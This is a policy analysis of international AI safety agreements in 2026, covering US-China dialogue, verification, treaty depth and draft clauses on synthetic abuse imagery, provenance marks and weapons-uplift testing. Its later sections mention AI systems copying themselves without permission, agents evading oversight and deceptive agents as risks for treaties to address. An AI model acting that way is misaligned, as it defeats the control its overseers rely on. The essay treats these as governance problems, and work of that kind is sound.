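In May 2026, the Trump administration and China announced that they would work together on AI guardrails. Few details had emerged by mid-June, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum*, written after the Shanghai conference in July, the analyst Xiaomeng Lu describes the two countries' AI dialogue as still taking shape, and safety as one of the few areas where their interests may begin to overlap.

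In a speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping publicly mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, but cautions that the speech does not make clear whether he shares the concerns of international safety researchers. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Negotiators would have to agree on what the term means before either side could commit to a measure.

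### What both powers have accepted

| Agreement | US | China | Binding? | Who checks? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | Signed | No | For states that ratify | The other parties, through reports | Not yet in force |
| Hiroshima code | Yes | No | No | Companies report on themselves | Framework updated in May |
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody | Later summits changed the emphasis |
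| Paris statement | No | Yes | No | Nobody | New Delhi summit followed |
| New Delhi declaration | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody | Next summit in Geneva in 2027 |
| UN resolutions of 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody | Dialogue resumes in May 2027 |
| WAICO agreement | No | Yes | Mainly on membership and budget | Its council | Signed by 37 states |
| G20 ministers' statement | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody | Adopted in September |

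Discrimination, privacy and transparency recur in the Council of Europe's treaty, the Hiroshima code, ASEAN's guides, the Bletchley Declaration and the American-led UN resolution. All of these texts recommend some kind of risk assessment or testing, and most mention ways to identify synthetic content. Help for countries with less capacity is an even more common theme, because it also appears in texts that contain little about particular harms.

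The agreements that both the United States and China accept contain no binding duties for AI companies, no numerical thresholds and no outside checks. Their most specific measures are probably the labels and tests in the UN resolution of March 2024, which the resolution only encourages states to promote. The two countries helped name these measures but left open who should carry them out and what happens if nobody does.

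Severe risks have become less prominent in international agreements since the Bletchley Declaration. The wording has also changed. The UN resolution calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, while the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) refer to "secure, reliable, trustworthy" deployment. The change in American policy in 2025 explains more of this shift than rivalry between the United States and China, since both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. A later American administration could therefore support stronger language again.

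China's absence from a text does not always mean it disagrees. It took part in the Seoul meeting and refused to join the statement, but it is not a member of the G7 and did not negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty. Chinese rules include some of the same measures, such as marks on synthetic content. A list of signatures can therefore understate how much China's policies have in common with those of the signatories.

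### Safety together with access

Many developing countries want agreements to cover access to AI as well as its dangers. Written consultations before the Geneva Dialogue drew more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups ranked safety first. At the UN in September 2025, Iraq, speaking for China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, asked for action on unequal infrastructure and skills.

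The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Most of those countries must rely on AI models whose design, price and availability they do not control.

This dependence can suddenly become a problem. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut off every foreign user, according to The Next Web. A hospital abroad that had built a service on one of these models would have lost that service, even if it had carefully followed its own country's rules. Chinese developers offer many models that anyone can download. A government cannot switch off copies that users already have, but having a copy also lets users remove the safeguards.

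China has used this difference in its diplomacy, and can offer models, training and infrastructure through WAICO. Kendra Schaefer, writing in DigiChina's forum, sees the organisation as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. In her reading, Xi is betting that the offer will appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules made without them. She considers the offer more attractive than most, but will not be convinced that it is gaining support until a broader range of countries joins. Countries that accept the offer could still end up dependent on a foreign supplier, in this case China.

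"Capacity" can mean having AI systems or being able to test them. Suppose Togo receives a free medical chatbot and the servers to run it. People can then ask for advice in Ewe, one of the country's languages, but the health ministry cannot tell how often the answers are wrong. If Togo also gets trained evaluators and a set of test questions in Ewe, it can find dangerous errors before they reach patients. This second kind of help is a safety measure, so a promise of both kinds would not force the country to choose between access and protection.

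Yao and colleagues also ask richer countries to help build local skills, computing infrastructure and tools for safety evaluation, instead of only selling equipment or offering short courses. Chatham House reports that Costa Rica proposed at the Geneva Dialogue to start by 2027 with shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. These steps would cost much less than a national supercomputer, but someone would still have to pay for translators, evaluators and secure computers. No binding agreement yet sets how much richer countries must contribute.

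## Whether shared risks and measures can support stronger agreements

The agreements that the United States and China have both accepted contain no binding duties for AI companies. Whether governments could agree on something stronger depends on five premises:

1. States share the risks.
2. They mean enough of the same thing by them to write one duty.
3. Other states can detect a breach.
4. States gain something by binding each other that they cannot get from their own laws.
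5. The states that host the leading developers will join.

All five can hold for one measure and fail for another, so there is no single answer for AI as a whole.

### One duty for different reasons

*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. This is good evidence that governments care about AI, but speeches don't commit leaders to anything, and these leaders had very different worries. Even a single government can be divided. The British government has struggled to agree on which risks its rules should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

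The first premise holds despite this objection, because states do not need to rank the risks in the same order. A government that worries most about jobs can still sign a treaty on child abuse material if it considers that harm serious enough to act on.

The second premise is harder to defend, since governments often use the same word for different things. Still, people who disagree about principles can often accept the same rule or result for different reasons, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges do this when they agree on who should win a case but not on why. Similarly, two governments could both require a mark on AI-generated images, one to protect people from fraud and the other to keep order online.

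An agreement on measures that governments support for different reasons is fragile when a case comes up that nobody foresaw. Suppose a treaty requires marks on synthetic speech, and a company releases an app that translates a caller's words and repeats them in the caller's own voice. A government worried about fraud might exempt the app because the caller is genuine, while one worried about public order might not. They can't settle the dispute by appealing to the treaty's purpose, because they never agreed on one. Negotiators could add detailed examples and a committee to decide new cases, but the committee only works if governments accept being outvoted.

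Sunstein's approach also fails if a government's reason determines what the rule contains, as with a duty against false information.

### Could other states detect a breach?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a large weapons programme for years. A treaty on AI could fail in the same way, because copying a model to another computer is far easier than moving a laboratory. According to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model parameters and training processes. American developers would probably object too, since the parameters are among their most valuable secrets.

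Some duties are easier to check than others. Anyone can check whether an image generator marks its pictures, without access to confidential information. Training a leading model is also easier to monitor than most software development because it takes large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. This is one reason why most of the treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) set thresholds for the number of operations used in training. The proposed thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> would exceed the lowest but not the highest.

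In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied when a treaty should relax its limits on AI and found that conditions that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate measures of risk. A limit on the number of training operations has the same drawback, since that number measures risk only indirectly. A ban on "dangerous models" would target risk more directly, but the parties would argue about whether each model was dangerous.

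### Depth, or how much an agreement changes

States comply with most of their treaties. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this may only show that many treaties require little. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

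Countries can comply fully with a treaty without changing what they do, if it only requires what they would have done anyway. Suppose a country would test eight of its ten most capable models without any treaty. It would already comply with a treaty that required it to test eight. If the treaty required all ten, the country might test nine and be in breach, but it would still have tested one more model than it otherwise would. The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires little new from the EU, which can meet most of the convention's duties through the AI Act.

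Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat, so Downs and colleagues expected them to need stronger enforcement. In a simplified form, a state that weighs only costs and benefits keeps its word if:

gain from cheating < chance of detection × cost of being caught

If skipping a test gave a country's developers a lead worth $100 million, and other states had a 25% chance of noticing, the cost of being caught would have to exceed $400 million to deter cheating. Better detection therefore reduces the punishment that a treaty needs. This matters for AI because, in the pessimistic scenario that Finke assumes, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputation.

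In 1993, the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes gave punishment less weight, arguing that most states intend to keep their treaties and usually breach them because the text is unclear or the government lacks money and staff. This probably describes Togo better than the United States or China. A country without trained evaluators needs help to comply, and a penalty would only leave it with less money to hire them.

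Another objection to the fourth premise is that treaties are unnecessary if national laws are becoming alike anyway. This is partly correct, since a country can make its own banks refund fraud victims without help from other countries. But a country that alone requires three months of AI testing puts its developers three months behind foreign competitors, a disadvantage they would avoid if every country required the same tests. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had this problem in mind when he warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", as reported in Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

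### Would the United States and China join?

The fifth premise is currently the weakest. In October 2026, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His administration objects to global governance of AI because it expects international rules to slow innovation and give China influence.

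Some of this objection is reasonable. Detailed technical rules could be out of date within a year, and American companies would suffer if they obeyed a treaty that a rival secretly broke. These are reasons to avoid a rigid treaty that nobody can verify, but they are much weaker reasons to avoid sharing incident reports or using a common file format.

Wilkinson and colleagues add that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. That is true of harm that American models cause in America, but it is less convincing for Chinese models that criminals anywhere can download, because American law has little influence over those models.

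The rivalry also makes it harder for other countries to mediate. In August 2026, Reuters's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) described a draft letter in which the United States warned dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined China's. In November, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticised a declaration by the United States and nine partners on sensitive technologies and supply chains.

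Middle powers, countries with some influence but without the leading developers, could try to start an agreement on their own. Their governments increasingly see the need to cooperate, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). They could also make joining a treaty a condition of access to their markets. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

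Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy in middle powers, doubts that these countries have enough leverage over the two leading powers. There is good reason for doubt, because a country that refuses the best model immediately loses its benefits, while the developer loses one customer among many. If twenty countries refused a model and one accepted it, companies in that country would gain an advantage over those in the other twenty. A threat to refuse a model is more credible from the EU, whose market is large, and for products that have good substitutes, such as image generators.

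### Three draft clauses

The premises are easier to judge with a specific text. The following clauses range from one that would change few laws to one that would change many.

| Draft clause | Who largely complies | Who would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Each party makes it a crime to produce or supply realistic AI-generated sexual images of children, or tools meant for producing them | United Kingdom; most of the EU | Countries whose laws require a real child or do not cover tools; in part, the United States |
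| Each party requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in a common format on AI-generated images, sound and video, without identifying the user | EU; California, for large providers | United States (federal law), United Kingdom and Japan, which have no general duty; China and India, which require their own identifiers |
| Before the release of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each party has an independent body test it for weapons uplift | EU, in part | United States, China, South Korea and any other country that hosts such developers |

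### The ban on synthetic child abuse material

The first clause has a precedent in the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which about 80 countries have joined. That convention already covers realistic sexual images of children who do not exist, but lets countries opt out of this part. The United States joined and limited its duty to what its constitution allows. It would probably insist on the same limit in a new agreement.

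The rule on images would be shallow, because so many governments already punish people who produce this material. The rule on tools would be deeper, since the EU and Britain are unusual in having acted against the tools themselves. A shared offence would also remove an obstacle to extradition that separate laws leave in place, which is that a country normally extradites a suspect only for an act that is a crime in both countries. Without a shared offence, if someone in a country that allows "nudification" tools for images of children sold them to users in Britain, British police might not be able to get the seller extradited.

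Other states could read the law to confirm that a party had passed it, and could use charities that trace this material to check whether the party enforced it. If a charity reported 200 pages to a country's police and 150 were still online a month later, other governments would have grounds to complain. These checks would miss images that offenders make and keep on their own computers, which would also be illegal.

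This clause passes all five premises, including the fifth, because both the United States and China already prohibit most of what it covers.

### The common provenance mark

A breach of the second clause would be the easiest to detect. An inspector could subscribe to 20 popular image generators in a country, make 50 pictures with each and run all 1,000 through a detector. If none of a generator's pictures had a mark, the inspector would know to report its provider. The check might take a week and would not require access to confidential models. It would miss unmarked pictures from open models that people run at home, so a country could pass the inspection and still have plenty of unmarked content.

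This clause is a good candidate for an incompletely theorized agreement, but the part about users would revive the dispute over reasons. China and India require identifiers, which can be traced to a user through the provider's records. China would probably refuse to sign an agreement that banned such identifiers, but if negotiators allowed them without limits, authorities could use a common format to trace critics.

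Negotiators could put the two kinds of information in separate records. The common record would state only that AI had made or altered the content, and detectors in other countries would ignore the record containing national identifiers. Other countries would then not have to build the ability to identify users into their products. A satirist in China would still be unprotected, because the provider could already identify them.

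The US federal government would have to adopt a new law, which is unlikely at the moment. Even without one, the clause could still have much of its effect, because Californian and EU law already require many American providers to mark their content. The clause would mean that detectors in other countries need to read only one format, and it would give smaller states a mark they could not have imposed alone.

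### The duty to test for weapons uplift

The third clause would require the most change, and several of the premises do not hold for it. Neither China nor the US federal government requires the tests it calls for, so the two countries with the most developers would have to change the most.

The clause would also need a limit on uplift above which a model is too dangerous to release, but uplift is hard to measure precisely. Suppose the parties agreed on a limit of 10 percentage points. If 20 of 100 people succeed at a task without the model and 32 of 100 succeed with it, the measured uplift is 12 points, but the true uplift could plausibly be from about 0 to 24. With 1,000 people in each group, the range would be about 8 to 16, which still includes the limit. Evaluators would need more than 3,600 people in each group to establish that a measured uplift of 12 points was over the limit.

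Regulators are unlikely to run a trial of this size for every model, so evaluators would mostly use question sets and expert judgement. Scholefield and colleagues explain that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, though passing does not necessarily mean it is dangerous. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute's view that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Some of the proposals they review would therefore require developers to provide positive evidence of safety before going ahead.

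Other governments could see whether a provider had published a test report, but not whether the testers had seriously tried to bring out the model's abilities. To check that, they would need access to the testers' records or the model itself, which double-blind evaluations could eventually make easier to grant. The clause also leaves a gap before release. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the July 2026 incident with OpenAI's models happened inside a private research environment, before any audit under the new voluntary American approval procedure would have taken place.

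A weaker agreement might be possible sooner. Governments could promise to have an independent body test such models and to warn each other about alarming results, without agreeing on a limit for release. Each country would still be free to release a dangerous model, but the others would at least know about it.

### Proposals that governments have not yet adopted

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable international bans by the end of 2026. Their examples of what could be banned include AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Governments have not reached such an agreement. Few national laws could serve as a basis for one, because these laws rarely prohibit AI systems that can help people build weapons or carry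 out cyberattacks.

The call is right that some uses are bad enough to forbid whatever their benefits, but a ban needs a threshold that both sides can check. For example, negotiators would have to decide whether a system "copies itself" when it starts a second copy on its owner's server to handle more customers, which is ordinary practice in cloud computing.

French President Emmanuel Macron has found more support for a less demanding text. Participants in talks in Paris backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The signatories of the resulting declaration, published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the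 risks alone.

Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French safety group that helped organise the red lines call, objected that the text lacks enforcement. The declaration may be shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, since the companies could sign it without accepting a penalty for breaking it. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November, and that Macron wants to make acceptance of the principles a condition for access to markets. That condition would add a penalty.

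Macron spoke by video to a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which the UN and the Barbadian government hosted together. There, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a framework for managing the risks of AI. It would include:

- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
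- help for countries that cannot put these measures into practice alone.

Guterres wants governments to develop the framework within a year and set up credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline is very ambitious for a binding text, and because he leaves office at the end of December 2026, someone else would have to persuade governments to meet it. A year could be enough to agree on common definitions, test formats and emergency contact points, which would be useful even without a treaty.

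Participants in Bridgetown also urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre had issued a call on the same subject, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

A week after Bridgetown, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute is due to set out standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

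The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact on AI because the United States and China are both members. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both countries. But the G20 decides by consensus, so either country could block the compact or reduce it to general phrases.

Britain's lack of a dedicated AI law is another weakness. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It would therefore be asking other countries to support independent checks that no British law requires of developers. A British law could serve as a model text and show that the checks are workable. But waiting avoids placing duties on British companies alone, which is the problem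 that an agreement is meant to solve.

### Treaties, recognised tests and other routes

Of the main routes, only a treaty creates legal duties between states, but it is slow. Negotiators can speed it up by starting with a framework convention, which sets general aims, and adding protocols with specific duties later. Governments did this for the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. A treaty on AI would also need to let states withdraw, since governments may quickly change their minds about the risks. For a treaty that limits computing power, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on how fast companies can build a large data centre. This is relatively short for a treaty, but a longer period could discourage governments from joining.

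Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another country's tests instead of repeating them. If a developer had to pass a six-week test in each of five markets, one after another, mutual recognition would cut its wait from 30 weeks to six. Companies therefore have a reason to support mutual recognition, whereas they rarely have one to support new duties. But they could all choose the most lenient tester, so participating countries would need the right to repeat a sample of tests. These countries would also have to decide which results are valid abroad, since a test in one language may reveal little about a model's answers in another.

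*We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, which Finlay (2026) wrote with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposes that a few countries run joint regulatory sandboxes, a smaller step that could give regulators practice. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators already test new products across borders in this way. The article also calls on the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the G7's code and widely used engineering standards.

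Technical standards suit the common provenance mark best, because engineers can agree on a file format without settling why governments want it. Standards can also gain legal force indirectly, because the World Trade Organization generally requires its members to base technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist. It is unclear how far this applies to an AI service delivered online. However, experts from large companies and rich countries often dominate the committees that write the standards.

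Governments can also put the same conditions in their contracts with AI companies. According to allAfrica, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants to be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency and says this "has to be a condition of the sale". Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little power to demand this alone. If the Caribbean governments bought together and used one contract, a supplier would have more to lose by refusing. Shared contract terms need no new law and could include incident reports and test results. But they don't apply to companies that never sell to governments, or to open models that anyone can download.

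Regional agreements are easier to negotiate because fewer governments have to agree, and neighbours often have similar laws. A regional agreement on incident reports could start with ten countries and admit others later, but it could deepen the division between American and Chinese partners if each group developed its own reporting formats. Guterres acknowledged that no single model suits every country and asked instead for comparable assessments and common terms, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report from Bridgetown. If regional agreements used the same definitions from the start, governments could connect them much more easily later.

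### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic about all of these routes for the most advanced AI. They argue that rapid progress may only become possible after a crisis, when refusing to cooperate is worse for governments than cooperating. There are precedents. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks. The response to COVID-19 was much less coordinated, which Wilkinson and colleagues treat as a warning.

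The Chatham House paper recommends that governments draft modular treaties now, including red lines, and give their AI institutes formal powers to respond to emergencies. It also recommends that rival governments set up direct contacts, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. It would leave difficult questions about enforcement and sovereignty until governments approve the drafts. This would make drafting easier but also postpone the question of how to detect a breach, and governments in the middle of a crisis might not have time to answer it well.

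Others object that the first crisis could be too severe to learn from. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency now. The British politician Yvette Cooper compared AI with nuclear weapons, on which governments agreed rules only after Hiroshima (The Next Web, *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*). Both positions can be right, because Wilkinson and colleagues predict what governments will do, while Chesterman, Hall and Cooper argue about what governments should do. Ready-made drafts would be useful in either case.

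### Could an agreement on present harms leave out the gravest risks?

States agree most about harms that have already happened and that their laws forbid. If negotiators start there, they may produce treaties on sexual deepfakes and labels for AI-generated content, declare success, and leave biological weapons and loss of control over AI for later. Those risks could kill far more people, but there are few or no recorded cases to persuade a reluctant government. Diplomats and technical experts also have limited time, so work on one treaty can delay another.

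Loss of control is a further difficulty for agreements. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter of 29 November that nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A government therefore could not guarantee that every AI system would stay under human control. It could instead promise specific conduct, such as requiring a tested way to shut a system down, human approval for critical actions and a report whenever an agent evades oversight.

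Supporters of starting with present harms reply that early agreements build trust and institutions that governments can use for harder problems. This argument is more convincing for some measures than for others. A channel for reporting incidents with faulty medical chatbots could also carry warnings about deceptive agents. Joint tests of ordinary failures train the evaluators who would also test whether a model helps people build weapons. A ban on synthetic child abuse material is worth having for its own sake, but governments would learn very little from it about detecting a dangerous model.

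Negotiators could reduce the danger by including near misses in any duty to report incidents, because the gravest risks are likely to appear first as near misses. They could also use the first agreement to set a date for talks on severe risks. Neither step would force a reluctant government to accept limits on its most capable models. Finke points out that governments accepted international nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, but many governments do not yet believe the same of AI.
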